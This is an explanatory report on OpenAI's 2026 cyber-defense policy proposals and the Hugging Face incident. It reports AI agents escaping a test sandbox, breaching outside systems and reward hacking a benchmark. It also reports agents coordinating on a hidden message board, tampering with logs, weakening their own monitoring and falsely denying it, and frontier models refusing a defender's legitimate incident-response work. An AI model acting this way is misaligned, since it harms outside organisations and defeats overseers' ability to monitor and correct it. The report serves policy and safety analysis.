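# OpenAI's blueprint for empowering cyber defenders with frontier AI

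## What OpenAI proposed, and the plans it builds on

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II: Empowering cyber defenders*, published on 21 October 2026, is a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity and advanced AI. It consists of a short announcement and a longer paper, which OpenAI calls a blueprint. The proposals are meant for state and federal lawmakers in the United States, their counterparts abroad, and the other companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI wants them to act soon, while defenders of computer systems can still get better AI than most attackers.

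The timing of the blueprint stems from an embarrassing incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window*, a post that predates the blueprint, that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. OpenAI had also published a cybersecurity plan in April, a proposal for federal law in June and an open letter in August, and much of the October blueprint makes sense only in light of those three documents.

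### From a flaw to a fix

A hospital might let patients read their test results on a web page whose address ends in a record number. The software checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the record belongs to them. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A logged-in stranger could change the last digit, see someone else's results, and write a short program that runs through every number and saves each page. That program is an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. The software's maker can send its customers a *patch*, a change to the software that adds the missing check, but the hospital stays open to attack until somebody there installs it.

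AI can speed up each of these steps. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or command line. It could read the hospital software's code, notice the missing check, write a program that proves the flaw is real, and draft the patch. The same model can also help a thief, who could use everything except the patch.

It therefore matters a good deal who has which model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI run most of their frontier models on servers they control, so they can add *safeguards*, which are measures that limit misuse of a model or harmful actions by it, such as refusals, monitoring and access rules. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its maker cannot take back downloaded copies, and users can try to remove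 the safeguards.

OpenAI calls the limited period in which defenders have stronger AI than most attackers the *defender's window*. *Defense Factory*, OpenAI's page about its automated system for finding and fixing its own flaws, charts three curves: the capability of frontier models, the capability of widely available models, and the strength of the defenses that organizations have put in place. The window is the gap between the last two. OpenAI gives two reasons to expect defenders to be ahead. They can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers are limited to open-weight ones.

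The curves are illustrations, as OpenAI states on the page, not measurements or forecasts. But the chart sets a stricter test than the blueprint's phrase "potentially temporary advantage". A hospital with access to a superb model and a patch it has not installed has an advantage by the phrase's standard but not by the chart's. The blueprint's opening pages give no evidence of whether the window exists or how long it might last.

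### A program in three parts

OpenAI's October blueprint describes the company's policy work on frontier AI as a program with three parts. "Building the foundations" covers common transparency and accountability rules for frontier labs, and public institutions that can evaluate models before release. "Empowering cyber defenders" is the subject of the blueprint itself. To help safety keep up with capability, "Pacing the frontier" would combine joint action by the labs with government measures that change the labs' incentives, make monitoring easier and encourage international cooperation.

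In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a set capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. In September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". So in the third part OpenAI would have to say whether and how anyone should slow frontier AI development.

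Two of the three parts exist. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the June proposal for federal law, has the same main title as the October blueprint and covers the subject of the first part. OpenAI promised concrete proposals for the third part "soon", but no paper called "part III" had been found by early December. In early November, the newest posts on OpenAI's *Global Affairs* page, which lists its policy news, were about AI infrastructure and a program called Grid Protectors.

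The nearest candidate for the third part is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman published with the company on 30 November. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they offer what OpenAI calls a starting point for shared safety standards. The subject fits the third part, but the paper does not have the series title. As a statement of principle about superintelligence, it also differs considerably from the package of incentives and monitoring that OpenAI had announced almost six weeks earlier.

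### The October proposals in outline

The blueprint's opening pages contain five groups of proposals. OpenAI's choice of verbs shows fairly well which of them would bind anyone:

- Governments should *require* frontier model developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. This is a legal duty.
- AI companies and governments should put advanced AI into defenders' hands. For the companies this is a voluntary step, since OpenAI attaches no obligation to it.
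- Governments should "catalyze" investment to modernize cyber defenses, where the old troubles are insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery. This means spending, but the verb leaves open how much of it would be public.
- Governments should strengthen public institutions. This is public action that would need public money, though the opening pages name no sum.
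- The industry should apply the lessons of incidents involving agents to alignment (making models act as their developers intend), monitoring, security and incident response. OpenAI calls for stronger standards across the industry here, so the step is partly voluntary and partly a matter for the legal duty above.

OpenAI's proposal would require model developers, users and the companies between them to secure their own systems. Suppose a startup sells hospitals an appointment-booking assistant that runs on a frontier model hosted by a cloud company. The cloud company is an *inference provider*, a service that hosts and runs AI models. The startup is a *deployer*, an organization that offers a model, or an application built on one, to end users. The model's developer, the cloud company, the startup and the hospital would each have to secure their own part. The proposal's opening pages define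 inference providers and deployers, but they don't define "users". The omission matters because a duty on a hospital's IT department is very different from a duty on a patient with a phone.

### April: an action plan for OpenAI itself

The first of the earlier documents contains none of that compulsion. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan of 29 April, argues against treating models with strong hacking skills as too dangerous for broad defensive use and limiting them to a few approved partners. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities spread quickly and attackers will not wait, so holding good tools back from defenders mostly hurts defenders. It also rejected unrestricted release, and called the course in between "controlled acceleration". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted this with the approach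 of Anthropic, which at the time favored tighter control and restricted access.

OpenAI argued in April that criminal groups do not need the most advanced models to do real harm, because capable mid-tier systems already help them. If that is right, withholding frontier models will not stop attackers, which strengthens the case for giving those models to defenders. But it also means that having better models does not protect defenders by itself, because attackers with weaker models can still break into systems whose owners have not fixed them.

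The plan has five pillars, and the first, "democratizing cyber defense", is about access. It relies on *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's vetting program, which gives approved users more permissive models for defensive work. More powerful or permissive models come with stricter vetting, security commitments and monitoring. OpenAI said it would widen the program to defenders at every level of government, to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and over time to allied countries. The first industry would be finance. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through security vendors, firms that manage security for clients, and programs supported by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

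In the second pillar, coordination, OpenAI asked government agencies to share intelligence about attackers faster and to help choose the sectors where frontier models would do the most good. It also suggested that government lead a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could exchange warnings and deploy urgent countermeasures. For exchanges between AI labs, OpenAI pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

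The remaining pillars concern OpenAI's own conduct. The company would better protect its model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, from both intruders and insiders. It would keep the ability to intervene after release, for example by cutting a customer's quota, requiring a new identity check or withdrawing access. It would also help ordinary people protect themselves. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT users were already sending more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam.

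Nearly everything in the plan was a promise by OpenAI about its own conduct. The plan includes no request for a law, a penalty or government funding, and nothing in it would have stopped the company from loosening its tiers later.

### June: a request for federal law

In its framework of 2 June, by contrast, OpenAI asked Congress to legislate, writing that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. The framework also went beyond cybersecurity to cover biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI.

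OpenAI's strategy had three parts. It called the first "reverse federalism", in which states first work out common rules and Congress then turns them into national law. OpenAI based its minimum requirements for a federal statute on three state measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, protect unreleased weights and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, and companies that failed to comply would face enforceable consequences. In return for accepting binding rules, OpenAI would get a single set of them, because the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

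The second part concerned the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the federal government. OpenAI wanted Congress to fund CAISI and make it permanent, and its director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. OpenAI also asked for CAISI to have faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

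This evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. Developers would decide whether to go ahead, and would then have to publish the findings and how they had responded. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A weak CAISI would therefore have little effect on launch dates. OpenAI seems to have recognized this risk, since it put building up the center's expertise ahead of giving it new duties.

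The October blueprint grew out of the third part, on resilience across government. In that part, OpenAI urged Congress and federal agencies to invest in AI for biological defense, cybersecurity and the protection of *critical infrastructure*, the systems society depends on, such as water, power, hospitals and banking. It also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. In June, OpenAI wrote only a few lines about cyber defense and cited the April plan as an example of what could be done.

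### Where the June paper and the White House differed

OpenAI called President Trump's recent executive order on advanced AI "an important step forward" and asked the government to build on it. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported in October that testing of frontier models under Trump had been voluntary and had aimed to measure what models can do, not to restrict them. OpenAI instead wanted mandatory testing, under a statute that a later president could not simply withdraw.

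There was a difference over openness as well. The June framework would oblige developers to publish what the evaluators found. By mid-October, as Johnson reported, the administration said it had agreed a framework for safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it had not released the text. (He calls the Commerce Department's testing center CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This looks like a newer name for CAISI.)

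However, OpenAI and the White House held similar positions on the power to stop a release, which not all other companies shared. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Google would have developers certify their own models to a body that industry pays for and government supervises. Meta rejects review before release altogether. Pielemeier and colleagues place OpenAI among the more cautious on pacing and write that it does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. That is true of the two OpenAI documents they list, but in its June framework, which they do not list, OpenAI says CAISI should not have that power.

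### August: an open letter to everyone

The Hugging Face incident came after the June framework and before OpenAI's next document, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from late August that other organizations also signed. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* named Microsoft and Google among the supporters on 28 August, and CPO Magazine reported that they also included Anthropic, security firms, and large energy and finance companies.

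The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. They set out three principles: existing security practice will not be enough, more defenders need AI with cyber skills, and the response must be collective because capabilities are advancing worldwide and no single company should control the future.

Requests to four groups follow:

- Every organization should make cyber defense an immediate priority for its leaders and fix the most dangerous weaknesses first. It should use cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems.
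- Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should test defenses continuously against frontier capabilities and help operators of critical infrastructure install the tools. They should judge progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly those organizations contain attacks and whether the fixes work.
- Governments should coordinate defense, pay for it where essential services cannot, speed up the expansion of trusted access programs, and impose costs on attackers.
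- Frontier AI companies should provide access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and make sure that people can trace each agent to someone accountable for it.

The letter sets no amounts, deadlines or penalties, which is unsurprising for a text that Google, Anthropic and Microsoft could all support. A critic quoted in CPO Magazine wanted to know that someone had paid for basic security before public money goes into AI on top of insecure infrastructure. The basics include taking the small computers that control industrial machinery off the public internet, separating networks from one another and keeping backups.

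The signatories would be unlikely to dispute the diagnosis, since they list weak authentication, excessive permissions and unpatched software as problems in their first principle. The disagreement is over what to buy first. A water utility with one technician has to choose, and the letter's long list of good practices doesn't indicate which to drop. The signatories would presumably answer that AI makes the basics cheaper. That may be true of finding a flaw in code, but it is harder to believe of rewiring a pumping station.

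### From promises to duties

OpenAI made voluntary promises in April, asked for laws in June, and returned to nonbinding appeals in August. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards, with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. The October blueprint covers cybersecurity, as the April and August documents did, and proposes laws, as the June document did.

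The clearest change is in who would carry the duties. In June OpenAI sketched a statute for frontier developers, and in October it extended the demand to inference providers, deployers and users. Its position on the security of model weights had changed in a similar way a few months earlier. In April OpenAI said it was working on this itself, and by June it wanted Congress to require it of OpenAI and its competitors.

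The October proposals would turn much of the security work into law but leave the sharing of models to the companies' discretion. OpenAI created trusted access as a company program, and the August signatories asked governments to help it grow, but the October blueprint's opening pages still don't require any AI company to admit a qualified defender. Under the terms on those pages, a hospital that OpenAI turns down would have no one to appeal to. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, because a company that must admit people would find it harder to keep the wrong ones out.

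The incident also exposed a gap in the June draft. OpenAI had proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", and that CAISI evaluate models before public release. The models that caused the damage at Hugging Face were being tested internally, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, so neither duty would clearly have covered them. The periodic outside assessments that OpenAI also proposed in June would have come closer, because they were to look at internal use of powerful models and at how companies monitor it. By October OpenAI was describing models that act inside the developer's own organization as a security problem for the whole industry.

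### Reception

No substantive published response to the October blueprint has come to light. Pielemeier and colleagues published their comparison twelve days after the blueprint but did not list it among their sources. They used OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda* and an essay by Chris Lehane. The lack of response is hard to interpret. The blueprint was OpenAI's fourth major statement on cyber defense or frontier law in six months, and it postponed its most contentious subject, pacing.

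Two senators had already asked for similar measures. Johnson reported that a week before the blueprint came out, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about AI models that had escaped their test environments and breached real organizations. They wanted federal security standards for the places where companies develop, train and test their models. They also wanted the Commerce Department's center, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy to serve as federal testing sites, and universities and independent evaluators to take part in the work. AI companies and auditors they choose currently do almost all of this testing.

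## The Hugging Face incident and what OpenAI drew from it

The blueprint's main evidence is OpenAI's own accident. OpenAI argues that the Hugging Face incident and "other misaligned model activity" show why the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. It emphasizes that nobody told its agents to target Hugging Face and writes that they got out "despite existing controls". But OpenAI's much longer account from August shows that the company was not using some of its best controls at the time and that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before, which affects what kind of rule the incident supports.

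### The test and the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that academic researchers built the test's 898 tasks from real flaws in popular software. Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, had a smaller role.

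OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do and decide what safeguards they would need on release. With the filters on, a model might refuse to write an exploit it was able to write, and the test would understate its ability. With them off, OpenAI relied on the isolation of the test environment to contain the models. That isolation failed, and the agents escaped to the internet and broke into other organizations' systems to look for answers to the test.

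The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
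| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
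| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two cases and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other companies. The agents also used accounts on four outside services and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a research cluster, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

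The activity ran from 8 to 19 July, and the victim noticed it first. OpenAI found out only because the agents had also attacked its own research systems and set off an alert there. Without that alert, OpenAI might have continued for some time to see itself only as a concerned customer.

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), and corrected that statement a week later. It had first described the more capable model as "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers. In the correction, OpenAI explained that the model was an internal prototype. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such corrections, as long as companies date them, because readers can then see what each company knew and when.

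### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter companion to the technical report, attributes the incident to the models' behavior, missing safeguards and the company's slow response.

The agents were cheating through *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward for a task without doing the task properly. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to act outside their permitted limits. OpenAI found that training had made this worse. The research model had sometimes earned rewards for probing the systems around it, and such probing had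 become more common during a training run.

Agents used the message board to combine many separate attempts into a joint one. They divided up the work, shared what they found and took on one another's goals. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. Other agents declined to take part.

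Much of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed, also by cheating. The published description of ExploitGym suggested that the scorer would check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the agents' behavior separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

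OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

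Both results come from experiments OpenAI itself ran after the incident. By then, it had studied what happened and used it to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so the first estimate may overstate the monitors' performance. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the test continued.

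OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. One team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. They had the affected service rebuilt, which unintentionally wiped the board, but the agents built a new one within days.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It cut its research systems' internet access and began moving risky code into stricter isolation. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. New training is meant to teach models to stop or ask when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

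Staff who respond to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, tests continued unless staff had a reason to stop them. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

These measures delayed OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But OpenAI adopted the measures voluntarily and could reverse them, which is one reason to require some of them by law.

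### The models that would not help

Hugging Face used AI at every stage of its response. A language model that sorts security alerts picked out the pattern that revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done.

Hugging Face first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own servers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. The analysis took hours, when it would usually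 take days.

Hugging Face did not know at the time what was attacking it, and guessed that someone had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or was using an open-weight model without restrictions. The attacker was in fact a frontier model in its developer's own lab. OpenAI's case for the defender's window assumes that defenders have frontier models while attackers have only open-weight ones, but in this incident the reverse was true.

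Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. It is a single incident, and Hugging Face did not publish the refused requests. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

The incident supports arguments for both tighter and looser safeguards. Models without their usual restrictions broke into Hugging Face's servers, but restrictions on models also kept Hugging Face from studying the attack. A filter that checks only the text of a request can't satisfy both demands, because a log of attack commands looks much the same whether a hospital's security team or a thief pastes it in. A filter loose enough to help the hospital will also help some thieves.

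The conflict is limited, though, because the two problems were different. OpenAI's test lacked working isolation, monitoring, and someone prepared to stop the run, while Hugging Face was hindered by refusals. A company can improve isolation and monitoring and still let its models answer more questions from people it has identified. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of vetted access during the investigation by admitting it to Trusted Access for Cyber, and such access is its general answer to the problem.

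This doesn't remove the danger. A model that will discuss live attack code with a defender is, in that respect, the kind of model OpenAI was testing in July, and any company that supplies one has to provide the supervision that OpenAI's test lacked. Hugging Face instead recommended having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an attack. That is good advice for a company whose business is hosting AI models, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to follow it. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

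### The other misaligned activity

Hugging Face was the worst case OpenAI found, but there were others, and OpenAI keeps a running list of them in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had bypassed other organizations' access controls or used exposed login details. In others they had left what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts on public sites that the owners had to clean up. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

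By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. (An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which matters mainly for reporting rules, also dates from June.) The count is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides what to publish, its review was still going on in late September, and it was searching millions of records of its models' work. A company with no such list may have better models or may not have searched for incidents.

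The list fits the hopeful reading that the trouble came before the August reforms, but the disclosure of 20 October, the day before the blueprint came out, fits it less well. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

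That account doesn't suggest damage on the scale of the July incident. But monitoring is central to OpenAI's remedy for that incident, and it works poorly if an agent can weaken the monitor. A standard would therefore have to require companies both to monitor their agents and to prevent the agents from changing the monitor's settings.

### From one company to the whole industry

OpenAI's argument for industry-wide standards is persuasive only if other companies' models behave in similar ways and other companies' controls are also too weak.

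*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents involving the agents of leading AI companies. Some agents did things their users had not wanted, some escaped from tests, and some made up their results. The incidents vary enormously in seriousness, and faking a test result is much less serious than breaking into someone's servers, but they show that the underlying tendencies are not unique to OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models, although it has an obvious interest in presenting the problem as shared.

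The evidence about controls is thinner. OpenAI had good monitors but left them off, and it restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. One company's report isn't enough to tell whether a competitor would have done better or worse. OpenAI also calls the event a "warning shot" for the world in its August post, but in the technical report it calls it "an outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The second description makes a weaker case for regulating everyone.

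A better argument for common rules is that a lab's tests can harm outsiders, while the burden of precautions falls on the lab. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, yet it had to rebuild its servers and replace its credentials. OpenAI reports that its new precautions have caused significant cost and delay. A company that takes such precautions alone will be tempted to cut them when a rival gets ahead, and a rule that binds all labs removes some of that temptation. This argument holds even if every other lab is more careful than OpenAI was.

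The July incident supports fairly specific rules for monitoring internal tests, giving someone the authority to stop them, and warning outsiders promptly. It also gives some support for a duty on companies that host models, because Hugging Face had its own flaws to fix. It gives much less support for new duties on hospitals that use chatbots or the startups that sell them, because no comparable organization was involved. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

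### Rogue agents or poor supervision

Some critics think OpenAI has drawn the wrong lesson altogether. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the words OpenAI uses. They argue that investigators who focus on what the models did, and neglect the test's design and the managers' decisions, risk helping OpenAI defend itself. They had in mind the investigations then under way by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

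The security company Recorded Future makes a similar point in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It accepts that OpenAI may have had to remove safeguards to measure what the models could do, but argues that OpenAI should then have relied more heavily on other controls to compensate.

Poor supervision explains why a contained problem became an emergency for another organization. OpenAI's timeline includes three warnings before the break-in (in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July), and any of them could have led it to end the test. OpenAI also had a monitor that it estimates would have raised an alert in time.

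It doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that blaming the incident entirely on a badly built test misses the point, because nobody had asked the models to do any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

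The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Better supervision would probably have stopped the July break-in, so it is the right thing to require first. But it will be less effective if models get better at evading it, and the October disclosure is an early reason to worry that they might. Rules should therefore cover the models as well as the people, so that they address evasion and still hold managers responsible.

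Outsiders still know much more about the agents' reasoning than about the staff's. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI to study how the models behaved. OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, which began after all three warnings and ended before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and examine their training data. That access would help explain the agents' behavior, but to learn why the test was still running on 28 June, an investigator would have to interview the people who were on call.

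## How long defenders can stay ahead of attackers

The October blueprint is urgent because OpenAI expects defenders to lose their advantage in AI. OpenAI calls the defender's window "brief" but doesn't give a length. Since the summer, several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, and found gaps of about two to seven months. Whether that gives defenders enough time depends mostly on how fast organizations can repair their systems.

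OpenAI argues that the models best at hacking are closed, and that their developers give the strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders first. Some months later, another company releases an open-weight model with similar abilities, which anyone can use, including thieves. OpenAI concludes that defenders should spend those months fixing the flaws that the open-weight model will be able to find. Brockman made this case in August, when he wrote that open-weight models had cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier". If a frontier model can find the missing check in the hospital's test-results page in April, and an open-weight model can find it in September, the hospital has five months to fix it.

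A hospital can still be breached while defenders have better models than attackers. It may not be among the vetted defenders, it may need more than five months to fix a flaw, or its flaws may be so simple that attackers can exploit them without a better model. The lead in models is only an upper limit on how long defenders can stay ahead, because in OpenAI's own chart that window closes when widely available models overtake the defenses organizations have actually put in place.

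### Measuring the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the most detailed cyber comparison. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as breaking into web applications and working out what a compiled program does. It also tested them in simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

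GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, but in the simulated network it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the closed models' lead has narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep up a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

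The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which may make up for part of the difference.

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Within months, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, from August, came close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many tests. GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165, while the best closed models in October scored 171. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3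 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, similarly compare GLM-5.3's skill at building complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier.

Epoch estimates the cyber gap at six to seven months, but it counts back from October, almost two months after GLM-5.3 became public. Defenders need to know how long a new skill stays out of attackers' hands. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview passed the score in April that GLM-5.3 later reached, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, so the lead at that skill level lasted four to five months. Epoch also cautions that some scores come from only a few tests, and the choice of test matters. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model from about June, on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws.

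The newest figures cover general ability, not hacking. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives.

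| Measured by | Skill tested | Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | 4–5 months, from the release dates |
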